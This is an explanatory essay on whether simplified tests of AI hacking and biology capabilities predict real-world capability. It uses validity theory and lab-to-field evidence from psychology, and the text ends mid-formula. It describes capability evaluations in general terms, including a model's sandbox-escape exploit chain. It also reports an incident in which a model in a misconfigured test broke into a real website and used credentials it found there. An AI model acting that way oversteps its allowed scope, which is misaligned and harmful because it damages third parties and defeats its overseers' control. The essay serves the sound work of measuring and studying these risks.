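# Do Simplified Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities Predict Real-World Capability?

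## What is a toy-target evaluation, and why is it used?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a dangerous virus. Developers and governments use the results to decide how to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. They mostly run these tests on toy targets, which are simplified stand-ins for what an attacker would really attack or make. A toy target might be a security puzzle, a small program, a simulated network, a set of exam questions or a harmless laboratory exercise. The testers want to learn about the field, meaning the real companies, software and laboratories where the harm would happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same kind of testing to nuclear knowledge, deception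 and autonomy, among other things, and judges that the science behind it "is not fully mature".

In December 2025, before releasing a programming model called GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI had to judge the model's real-world hacking ability from tests on toy targets. In one test, the model works from a Linux computer and attacks a separate virtual machine running vulnerable software. It has to find the weakness over the network, use it to run commands on the virtual machine, and retrieve a secret string called the flag. GPT-5.2-Codex did better on professional-level puzzles of this sort than any earlier OpenAI model. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave it other short hacking tasks, and it averaged 80% on finding and exploiting flaws and 79% on simulated network attacks. It solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning and carrying out an attack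 in many stages.

OpenAI decided that the model fell short of "High", its label for a model that would remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that excelling on all three of the company's own hacking tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for that label. Yet OpenAI did act on puzzle scores. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published the same month as the addendum, reports that scores rose from 27% in August to 76% in November and that the company had begun planning as though each new model could reach High.

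### Some security vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something it should not, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. Suppose a web page asks for a visitor's name, and the program behind the page pastes whatever the visitor types into an operating system command. Pasting the text in unchecked is the vulnerability, and a "name" that contains a second command is an exploit.

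A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed, but testers sometimes use the term more loosely. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark built on known flaws in real web applications, has a "zero-day" setting, in which the model gets only a general description of the task, and a "one-day" setting, in which it also gets a description of the flaw. The zero-day setting is harder, but a model that succeeds in it has not discovered a new zero-day, because other people already knew about the flaw.

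An exploit mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can redirect the program does not know where to send it. Another, the sandbox, confines a program so that whoever takes it over still cannot reach the rest of the computer. A hardened target has many such protections, and an attacker usually has to chain several exploits to get through them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a chain, which the company's model GPT-6 Astra built against a hardened browser. Once the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

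### The main kinds of toy target

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges began as contests between human hackers, who score points by breaking into a prepared system and retrieving the flag. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark from Stanford University, collects 40 professional-level challenges from four such contests. Some involve a server, as in OpenAI's test. In others, the solver breaks the encryption protecting the flag or takes a program apart to see how it works.

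The simplest target is a small program with a known flaw. In one of the 15 tasks in the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), the model must analyse a program that asks for a password and extract the flag from it. Another task uses a Python service that will execute any command sent to the right address. The model has to find a flag in both, so this kind of target overlaps with the CTF challenge. The tester knows where the flaw is, and the model has little code to search, whereas a web browser has millions of lines.

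A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many linked steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps between the first look around a company network and full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the exercise leaves out the initial break-in.

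In biology, the usual toy target is a question set. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it tests ordinary laboratory skills that a weapon maker would also need. The questions are hard even for experts, who scored 21.1% on those without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI built a similar set by asking scientists to write down unpublished protocols they had used, insert a realistic mistake and describe the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong.

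Harmless laboratory stand-ins come closer to the real activity because people handle real equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. Half could use AI models, and half had only the internet.

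### Why evaluators simplify

The most direct way to test whether a model can break into a hospital's computer network would be to let it try, but that would endanger patients and, without the hospital's permission, be a crime. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers have to rely on proxy tasks, and they accept that this makes it uncertain whether the results carry over to the real world.

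A simplified test can cause real damage if its isolation fails. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular had been running CTF-style tests that were supposed to be offline. A configuration error left them connected to the internet, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials to operate it.

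Toy-target evaluations also cost less than more realistic tests. Irregular paid an average of $5.90 in model usage for each success by GPT-5.2-Codex on its small vulnerability tasks. The biology trial needed an ethics board, a laboratory, and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Cyber ranges fall somewhere between the two. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that a realistic range needs dedicated servers, several operating systems, firewalls and monitoring tools, and that the people who can build one are mostly busy defending real networks.

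Toy targets also let testers repeat a test under the same conditions. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers learn little from a single run. 3CB ran each model at least ten times on each task, and its software resets the small environment after every run. Testers could not do this on a live company network, because the network changes from day to day and its owners would fix the flaw after a successful attack.

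A computer can score a CTF challenge without human judgement by checking whether the model's answer matches the flag. When the challenge comes from a public contest, the contest also provides a human comparison, such as the time the first team needed to solve it. The drawback, as Ghanem notes, is that the result is all or nothing, so testers who want to know how far a model got must add checkpoints or read its logs.

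Time limits are another reason to use simplified tests. AISI often has only a short period with a new model before its release, which is one reason it turned to automated tests early. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the outside tester Apollo Research three days in total. Apollo was looking for deception, but a hacking test with that deadline would be just as rushed. A study with human participants can take months, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models now advance from week to week.

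### What simplification removes or changes

Designers build a route to the flag into a CTF challenge, so a solver who is stuck, unlike an attacker facing a real system, knows that a solution exists. Models sometimes leave the prepared route. GPT-5.2-Codex, the first model to solve one of OpenAI's range scenarios, did so by a path the designers had not intended.

Toy targets are also small and tidy. Ghanem writes that a CTF challenge is at most a few linked software containers, all of which can reach one another, with few false leads. Most challenges run only Linux, although company networks have many Windows machines. OpenAI says its own ranges lack the clutter of a network in regular use, which makes the best path easier to spot.

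Most of these tests have no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch for an attack and respond as it happens. The ranges AISI used in April had neither defenders nor any penalty for setting off an alert. OpenAI's scoring doesn't penalize failed trials either, since a model passes a range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent trial, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, so a model that fails four times out of five would still pass about 97% of the time. Early failures might end a real attack on one well-monitored company, but they might not matter to a criminal who can try 16 poorly monitored companies and doesn't care which one he breaks into.

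Goals and feedback are clearer in toy-target evaluations than in real operations. Finding the flag confirms at once that the task is complete. A real intruder may have to spend a long time on approaches that fail, and then still has to get the stolen data out or make a machine do something. In biology, a troubleshooting question includes a description of the failure, whereas someone working in a lab has to notice it first, perhaps days after making the mistake.

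The tools are also close to ideal. OpenAI installs common hacking software on the model's computer in advance, and testers often switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse. But test conditions can also hold a model back, so a score on a toy target can understate real-world capability as well as overstate it. AISI stopped its April range runs at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) while performance was still improving. In 3CB, OpenAI's o1 models did poorly because safety filtering interfered.

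In July 2026, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that testers are checking only "the most bare bones fundamentals". He said they remain a long way from finding out whether a model could do harm in a real setting. Testers have been restoring some of the missing features. The range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. With their safeguards disabled, both models solved it in every completed run. Irregular now runs one of its test suites on real software and hardware, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

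### Capability, uplift and risk

People draw conclusions about capability, uplift and risk from test scores, and each conclusion needs its own evidence. Capability is what the model can do by itself under the conditions of the test. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose separating capability from uplift by running every task in three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Their uplift ratio, *U* = HAI / H, is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A second ratio, *S* = HAI / max(H, AI), compares people using the model with whichever does better alone. For example, if novices solve 10% of the problems alone and 40% with the model, while the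 model solves 60% alone, then *U* is 4 and *S* is about 0.67. The model helps the novices a great deal, but they still solve fewer problems with it than it solves alone. The uplift ratio needs careful reading because going from 1% to 4% also gives a *U* of 4, and the ratio has no finite value if people alone score zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a zero score for people alone as a warning that the model has made a new act possible.

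Something like the invented example has happened. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with access to AI models to novices with only the internet, on biology problems they could work through at a computer. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often beat the novices using them, so a tester who had only the models' own scores would have overestimated what these novices could do with them.

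Risk depends on much that neither measurement covers, including who wants to cause harm, whether they can get the model, what its safeguards block, and how well the victims defend themselves. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model could discover and exploit zero-days in real systems. Irregular had tested the model without the protections used in deployment, and warned readers not to take the result as a direct assessment of the protected model's potential for misuse. Anthropic also judges capability and risk separately in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Drawing on virology questions, automated tasks and expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, the company could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make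 and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It assumed that the model would, applied access controls and filters, and rated the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". That rating depends on the safeguards, because someone who got around them or stole the model would have the capability that the testers measured with the safeguards off.

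## What has to be true for a test score to say something about the real world?

If a model solves 30 of 40 hacking puzzles, its testers know it can solve those 30. To conclude that it could break into a hospital's network, they need further assumptions about what the puzzles measure and how the network differs from them. Psychologists and education researchers have studied this problem, which they call validity, for about a century, because schools and employers also use short tests to predict what people will do later.

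American professional associations in education and psychology define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Validity is therefore a property of a conclusion, and the associations' chapter *Validity* calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Testers have to defend each conclusion separately. For example, a set of CTF challenges could be good evidence about which of two models is better at finding flaws in web applications, but poor evidence about whether either could shut down a power company.

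### Criteria, content and constructs

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests people by having them arrange blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but a job applicant's score may predict something that matters, such as later performance at work. That outcome is the criterion. To check criterion validity, a researcher gives people the test, measures the outcome independently and calculates how closely the two agree. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive validity if the outcome comes later, and concurrent validity if it comes at about the same time. For a hacking test, a suitable criterion might be the model's success in authorized attacks on live company networks.

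Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks are a fair sample of the activity the tester cares about. The tester establishes it by defining the whole set of relevant tasks and sampling from it systematically. For instance, a tester could list every flaw a software company fixed last year and pick 50 at random. Cybench takes its challenges from hacking contests, whose organizers had no particular reason to match the mix of flaws in real networks.

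When no satisfactory criterion exists and nobody can list all the relevant tasks, researchers have to ask what underlying attribute explains the scores. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct. Hacking ability and anxiety are both constructs, because a tester can observe only their effects. Construct validity is how well the scores reflect the construct the tester wants to measure. People who test for dangerous capabilities usually have to rely on construct validity, since they can rarely measure a criterion safely.

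Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.) The 0.50 correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because ambitious students might sweat too. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals, then anxiety explains the pattern better than ambition does.

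A construct's nomological network is the set of relationships that a theory predicts for it. For hacking ability, the network might include the predictions that models with higher scores find more flaws in unfamiliar software, and that a model's score barely changes when testers rename the files in a challenge. Building such a network is slow, but Cronbach and Meehl see a practical reason to do it, which is that a counselor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation where nobody has checked the test's predictions. A government has the same difficulty when it wants to know what next year's model could do to a water company.

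Testers can also check whether training improves more than the test score. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that if coaching improves both a pupil's test score and schoolwork, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. Likewise, if a developer trains a model on thousands of CTF challenges and its CTF score doubles, but the model finds no more flaws in real software than before, the score has become a worse guide to hacking ability. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people work. When students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores are weak evidence about their mathematical ability. Testers of AI models can look for similar errors in the logs.

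A criterion can also be a poor measure, so a disagreement between test and criterion doesn't show which one is wrong. Known attacks by criminals using AI would be an obvious criterion for a hacking test, but the most skillful attacks might go unnoticed, and investigators might not learn which tools the attackers used. Cronbach and Meehl draw a comparison with the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted more than their own sense of touch.

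In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every test score reflects both the trait being studied and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). They reanalyze a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have depended more on how children rate one another than on courtesy. Similarly, two CTF suites may rank models alike partly because they share a puzzle format. Agreement between a CTF suite and an audit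 of real software would be stronger evidence that both measure the same ability.

### What a test leaves out and what it adds

Samuel Messick, whose work shaped later validity theory, described two main ways a test can fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out part of the ability. On AISI's undefended April ranges, a model that attacked noisily could score as well as a stealthy one. If "ability to take over a company network" includes staying hidden, those ranges didn't test all of it.

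Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the ability being tested. A model scores too high if it has memorized a published solution, and too low if it finds the flaw but reports the flag in the wrong format. Safety filtering, which is unrelated to hacking skill, lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1 models in the 3CB benchmark.

Whether an influence on a test score is irrelevant depends on the conclusion drawn from the score. Campbell and Fiske point out that an influence one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to study. In tests of AI models, refusals are relevant when measuring what the public can get from the released product, but they distort a measurement of what the model could do if thieves stole it and removed its safeguards.

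Making a test more realistic can reduce one of Messick's threats while increasing the other. A range with dozens of machines and commercial monitoring software includes more of a real attack, but a model may fail there because the simulation crashes or a tool won't install. A small password program avoids those failures but leaves out most of the attack.

### From an experiment to other people and places

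Campbell and Stanley drew a related distinction for experiments in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the result would hold for. They consider internal validity the minimum for interpreting any experiment, and they describe external validity as a question no one can ever fully answer.

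They list eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. One threat to internal validity is a change in the measuring instrument. If a developer tests an old model with simple tools and a new one with better tools, the difference in scores reflects both the model and the tools. Another is uneven dropout. In the trial of AI help for biology novices, the comparison would have been unfair if the weakest participants had quit one group more often than the other. One threat to external validity is that people may respond differently because they know they are in an experiment. A supervised novice in a university laboratory may try harder, or give up sooner, than someone working in secret.

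Campbell and Stanley warn that a feature that strengthens one kind of validity, internal or external, often weakens the other. Resetting the environment after every run, as 3CB does, makes comparisons between models fairer, but a real intruder gets no reset and leaves traces with each failed attempt.

*Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes a checklist that Lee Cronbach later developed for specifying how the cases in a study differ from the cases its result is meant to cover. Every study has units, the treatments they receive, observations of the outcome, and settings. Cronbach writes *utos* for the particular ones in the study and *UTOS* for the wider domain that the researcher is asking about. A third label, *\*UTOS*, covers cases that differ from anything the researcher observed.

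In the biology trial, the units were novices, the treatment was access to AI models from mid-2025, the observations were whether participants completed the tasks, and the setting was a supervised laboratory. Applying the result to similar novices in a similar laboratory is a fairly small step. Applying it to a trained microbiologist with a 2027 model, a year to spend and an improvised laboratory changes the unit, the treatment and the setting. The observations needed also change if the question is whether this person could make a working weapon. Writing out the four items this way lets a tester see which of them the evidence covers.

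Shadish and colleagues add that narrow experiments can still be valuable, because researchers sometimes only need to show that an effect is possible. If a model successfully attacks a hardened browser once, researchers know it can do so, even if they don't know how often it would succeed.

### From one CTF score to a decision

The measurement researcher Michael Kane recommends writing out each inference between a performance and the decision based on it, then testing the assumptions behind each one. He names four inferences, which are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For a hacking test, it helps to split extrapolation into two inferences, one from the test to an underlying ability and one from that ability to real-world hacking. The model that solved 30 of 40 challenges illustrates these inferences.

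The model's observed score is 30/40, or 0.75. Even this score rests on the assumption that a correct flag means the model solved the challenge. The model might have found the flag in a published solution, or in a file the designers left behind by mistake.

Testers want to know the model's expected score across all the challenges they might reasonably have used. Kane calls this wider set the "universe of generalisation", as *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015) explains. If the 40 challenges are a random sample from it, the standard error of the score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40), or about 0.07, and the expected score probably lies between about 0.62 and 0.88. Challenges from a few contests are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. Generalizability theory, a statistical method for separating sources of error, can help estimate that uncertainty.

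**The underlying ability.** The next inference is that the model does well on these challenges because it is good at hacking. To support this, testers need the evidence for construct validity that Cronbach and Meehl describe. They also need to say what hacking ability includes, since finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit and moving through a network might be separate skills.

**Performance in the field.** A capable model may still fail against a real target if some other requirement, such as patience or secrecy, limits what it can do. The inference from capability to field performance usually has the least direct evidence behind it, because few testers have measured how models perform against real targets.

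A developer might restrict the model, add monitoring or release it. The choice depends on the model's predicted performance and on how much harm would come from adding an unnecessary safeguard or omitting a necessary one. When OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach its "High" level, it acted before the earlier inferences were secure. That can be sensible if an unnecessary safeguard would do much less harm than a missing one.

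If testers are 90% confident in each of the five inferences in the chain, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 0.9^5, or about 59%, confident that all five hold. Adding more challenges of the same kind would narrow the range around 0.75 but would not strengthen the inference about the field.

### Ranking models correctly and still getting the level wrong

A latent factor model puts the relationship between test and field into algebra. "Latent" means that the ability is hidden, and researchers infer it from the scores. In the simplest version,

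*T* = *aA* + *e*

*C* = *bA* + *u*

Here *T* is a model's test score, *C* is its result on the criterion, and *A* is its ability. The loadings *a* and *b* measure how strongly *T* and *C* depend on *A*, and *e* and *u* are errors. Suppose that *T*, *C* and *A* each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are unrelated to *A* and to each other. The correlation between *T* and *C* is then *a* × *b*, which is 0.72 for loadings of 0.9 and 0.8.

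If the errors are related, the correlation can mislead. Suppose the testers use the same tool-handling software in the CTF suite and the field trial, and it suits some models better than others. The software then raises or lowers both of a model's results together, so the correlation is higher than ability alone would make it. Campbell and Fiske worried about shared methods like this one.

Researchers can rarely measure a loading directly, but Cronbach and Meehl show how to put limits on it. Their example is a test of creativity, defined as separate from knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variation does not reflect creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% does. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and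 84%. Cronbach and Meehl want researchers to report a range like this instead of declaring a test valid.

A test can correlate perfectly with field performance without showing how high that performance is. The equations leave out average performance because they set every mean to 0. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a CTF suite, and break into 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of real targets. The correlation is 1, and the suite ranks the models correctly. But someone who took the best model's score as its success rate against real targets would overestimate that rate by 85 percentage points.

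A tester who has both test and field results could fit the line *field success = 0.1 × test score − 4*, in percentage points, and predict the level of field success well. Without field results, the tester can't find the 0.1 or the 4. The line also can't predict more than 6% field success, because no model can score above 100% on the test. If later models succeeded against 60% of real targets, they would all still get the same test score.

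A correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. If the models range from tiny to the best available, almost any two tests will correlate, because the large models score higher on both. The same tests might rank the three or four strongest models differently, and safety decisions usually concern those models.

### When the field has a different mix of targets

One reason for a wrong level is that the suite contains too many easy tasks. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can carry a result from one population to another by reweighting it. Applied to hacking tests, their formula is

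*field success = Σ (success on a target type × share of that type in the field)*

where Σ means adding up over all the types.

Suppose 80% of a test suite's tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and a model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Suppose also that 10% of real-world targets are easy and 90% are hard. The model's predicted success rate there is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The model is equally capable in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard tasks.

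The mix can even reverse a ranking. Suppose another model succeeds on 70% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. It scores 0.64 on the suite, below the first model's 0.76, but its predicted success in the field is 0.43, above the first model's 0.27. A single ability can't explain both results, because the first model is better at easy tasks and the second is better at hard ones.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. If only ten of the suite's 50 tasks are hard, and those ten determine most of the field estimate, the standard error rises from about 0.05 for the suite score to about 0.11 for the field estimate. Testers who expect mostly hard tasks in the field should therefore include many more of them in the suite, even if that lowers its overall score.

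To use the formula, a tester must know the mix of targets in the field, which depends on which targets attackers choose. For a spy who needs to enter one hardened ministry, the field is a single hard target. A criminal who can recognize easy targets and attacks only those will succeed about 90% of the time, even if most companies are hard to attack. The formula also assumes that a "hard" target in the suite is as difficult for the model as a "hard" target in the field. If hard targets in the field contain a hundred times as much code, they belong in a different category from the suite's hard targets.

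Reweighting cannot correct for a feature that is missing from the suite. Suppose half of the targets in the field have an active defender, and the suite has none. To use the formula, the tester now needs the model's success rate against defended targets, but has no data on it. If the two halves have the same mix of easy and hard targets, the model succeeds against 27% of the undefended ones. Its success rate against the defended ones could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which puts its overall rate between 13.5% and 63.5%. A tester who assumes that defenders never help an attacker can lower the upper limit to 27%, but that assumption comes from knowledge of defenders, not from the test. If every target has a defender, the limits without such an assumption are 0 and 100%, and a thousand more undefended challenges would not narrow them.

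### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of AI benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used an AI model and then human reviewers to narrow these to 445 benchmarks, which 29 experts assessed.

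Most papers (78%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took their tasks only from conveniently available data. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

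Bean and colleagues use the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, to illustrate the sampling problem. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not reveal trouble with large numbers. In Messick's terms, the exam underrepresents mathematical ability. Bean and colleagues also found that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a special format, which is itself difficult for some models.

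The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (an average score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, because it covers academic conferences. Many dangerous capability evaluations are released this way, so the review supports only a cautious guess about them.

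In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergence and discrimination directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers wanted to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and four with formatting problems. On the remaining 48, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts did.

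Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Many safety benchmarks agreed only weakly even when they were meant to measure the same concept, although Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several parts. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

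BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one of its questions, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

A hacking or biology benchmark may also mostly measure general ability if its scores rise and fall with those of every other benchmark. It might still predict success in the real world if general ability is what attackers need. But such a biology benchmark would be a poor guide after a developer removed dangerous biology from a model's training data, because the model's general ability could keep its score high while its specialist knowledge fell. Desai and colleagues tested only tasks with a single question and answer, so their results don't show whether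 long hacking tasks have this problem.

In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked for that general ability by fitting a latent factor model to the scores of 4,395 publicly available language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions covered skills from simple logic to detecting sarcasm. The equation, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, extends the earlier one to many tests and several abilities, where *x* holds a language model's scores, *f* its abilities, *L* the loadings and *e* the errors. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a proxy for size rather than a distinct ability.

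Kearns then built a version in which size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor split into two of similar importance, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to explain most of the change. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a "general ability" from a straight-line model when scores cannot go above 100%.

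The thesis also includes a prediction exercise close to what safety testers need. Kearns set aside each of the 19 tests in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models on the missing test to predict the results of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new method, 1.47 with an existing method that also combines several benchmark scores, and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. All three methods made larger errors on the strongest models than on the weaker ones used to fit them, even though every test came from the same collection of multiple-choice questions.

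## How well do laboratory findings hold up in the field in other sciences?

Psychologists, economists, doctors and employers have for decades compared test and laboratory results with results in the field. Few testers of AI models have made this comparison. In psychology, laboratory studies usually get the direction of an effect right but often get its size wrong. In one case in medicine, doctors chose a treatment based on a trusted stand-in measure, and the treatment killed people.

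### Two large comparisons in psychology

*Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) compared the average effect in laboratory studies with the average effect in field studies of the same question. It gathered 38 such pairs, on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory, from 21 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many earlier ones. It expressed each effect in standard deviations, so if one group averages 6, another averages 5, and the standard deviation is 2, the effect is 0.5. Across the 38 pairs, laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73.

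Laboratory and field results agreed less closely in some individual pairs. The effect of media violence on aggression was 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.42 in the field. Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group, fell from 0.47 to 0.25. In six of the 38 pairs, the effect changed direction. For example, ingratiating behavior such as flattery improved people's evaluations in university studies (0.38) but slightly worsened them in the field (−0.07).

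The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. Mitchell put every effect on a scale from −1 to 1. The overall correlation was 0.71 without one extreme pair and 0.64 with it. Of the 215 pairs in which neither effect was zero, 30 (14%) changed direction. The results varied a great deal by subfield and by the size of the laboratory effect:

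| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-organizational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | about 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26.3% |
| Small (up to 0.20) | 112 | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium (0.20 to 0.40) | 66 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Large (above 0.40) | 38 | 0.83 | 2.6% |

Industrial-organizational psychologists study behavior at work, such as hiring and training. Without their results, the overall correlation between laboratory and field findings falls to 0.55. Laboratory findings in social psychology match field findings less closely, partly because social psychologists study more small effects. Correlations also vary within subfields. Laboratory and field findings correlated at 0.97 in studies of organizational behavior, but at 0.74 in studies of personnel evaluation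 and job performance. For comparisons of men and women, the correlation was only 0.28 across 22 pairs. Anderson and colleagues had only six such comparisons and did not analyze subfields separately, so their single figure did not show most of this variation.

### What a correlation of effect sizes shows

A high correlation means that effects that are relatively large in the laboratory tend to be relatively large in the field. As with CTF scores and field success, the sizes need not match, and an effect can change sign. For example, if three effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the laboratory and −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the field, the correlation is 1, even though the first effect has reversed and the other two have shrunk.

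Averages can also hide errors. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average because overestimates and underestimates canceled out, but the standard deviation of the difference was 0.18, slightly more than the average effect (0.17). *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality?* argues that laboratory effect sizes predict real-world ones so unreliably that they do not matter. That claim is too broad, given Mitchell's results for large effects and workplace psychology, but a researcher with one small laboratory effect has little basis for predicting its size outside the laboratory.

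The pairs also give a favorable picture of laboratory research. Anderson and colleagues point out that researchers write meta-analyses about topics that have already produced a series of successful studies, and that pooling many studies averages out the quirks of each. A new set of hacking puzzles is more like a single study than a pooled average. But field studies also contain errors, which lower the correlation even when the laboratory result is right.

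These figures come from psychologists comparing effects, meaning differences between groups or conditions. The biology trial also measured an effect, the difference between novices with and without AI models. A score of 75% on a CTF suite is a level of performance, and neither comparison tested whether levels carry over from the laboratory to the field.

### The economists' dispute over laboratory games

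Economists have argued about whether people are as generous in ordinary life as they are in the laboratory. Many of their experiments use games in which players can help others at their own expense. In the dictator game, for instance, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say. Players often give some away, and some economists took this as a measure of how much people care about others in ordinary life.

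Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, objected that laboratories encourage generosity. They modeled a person's satisfaction with an action *a* as

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

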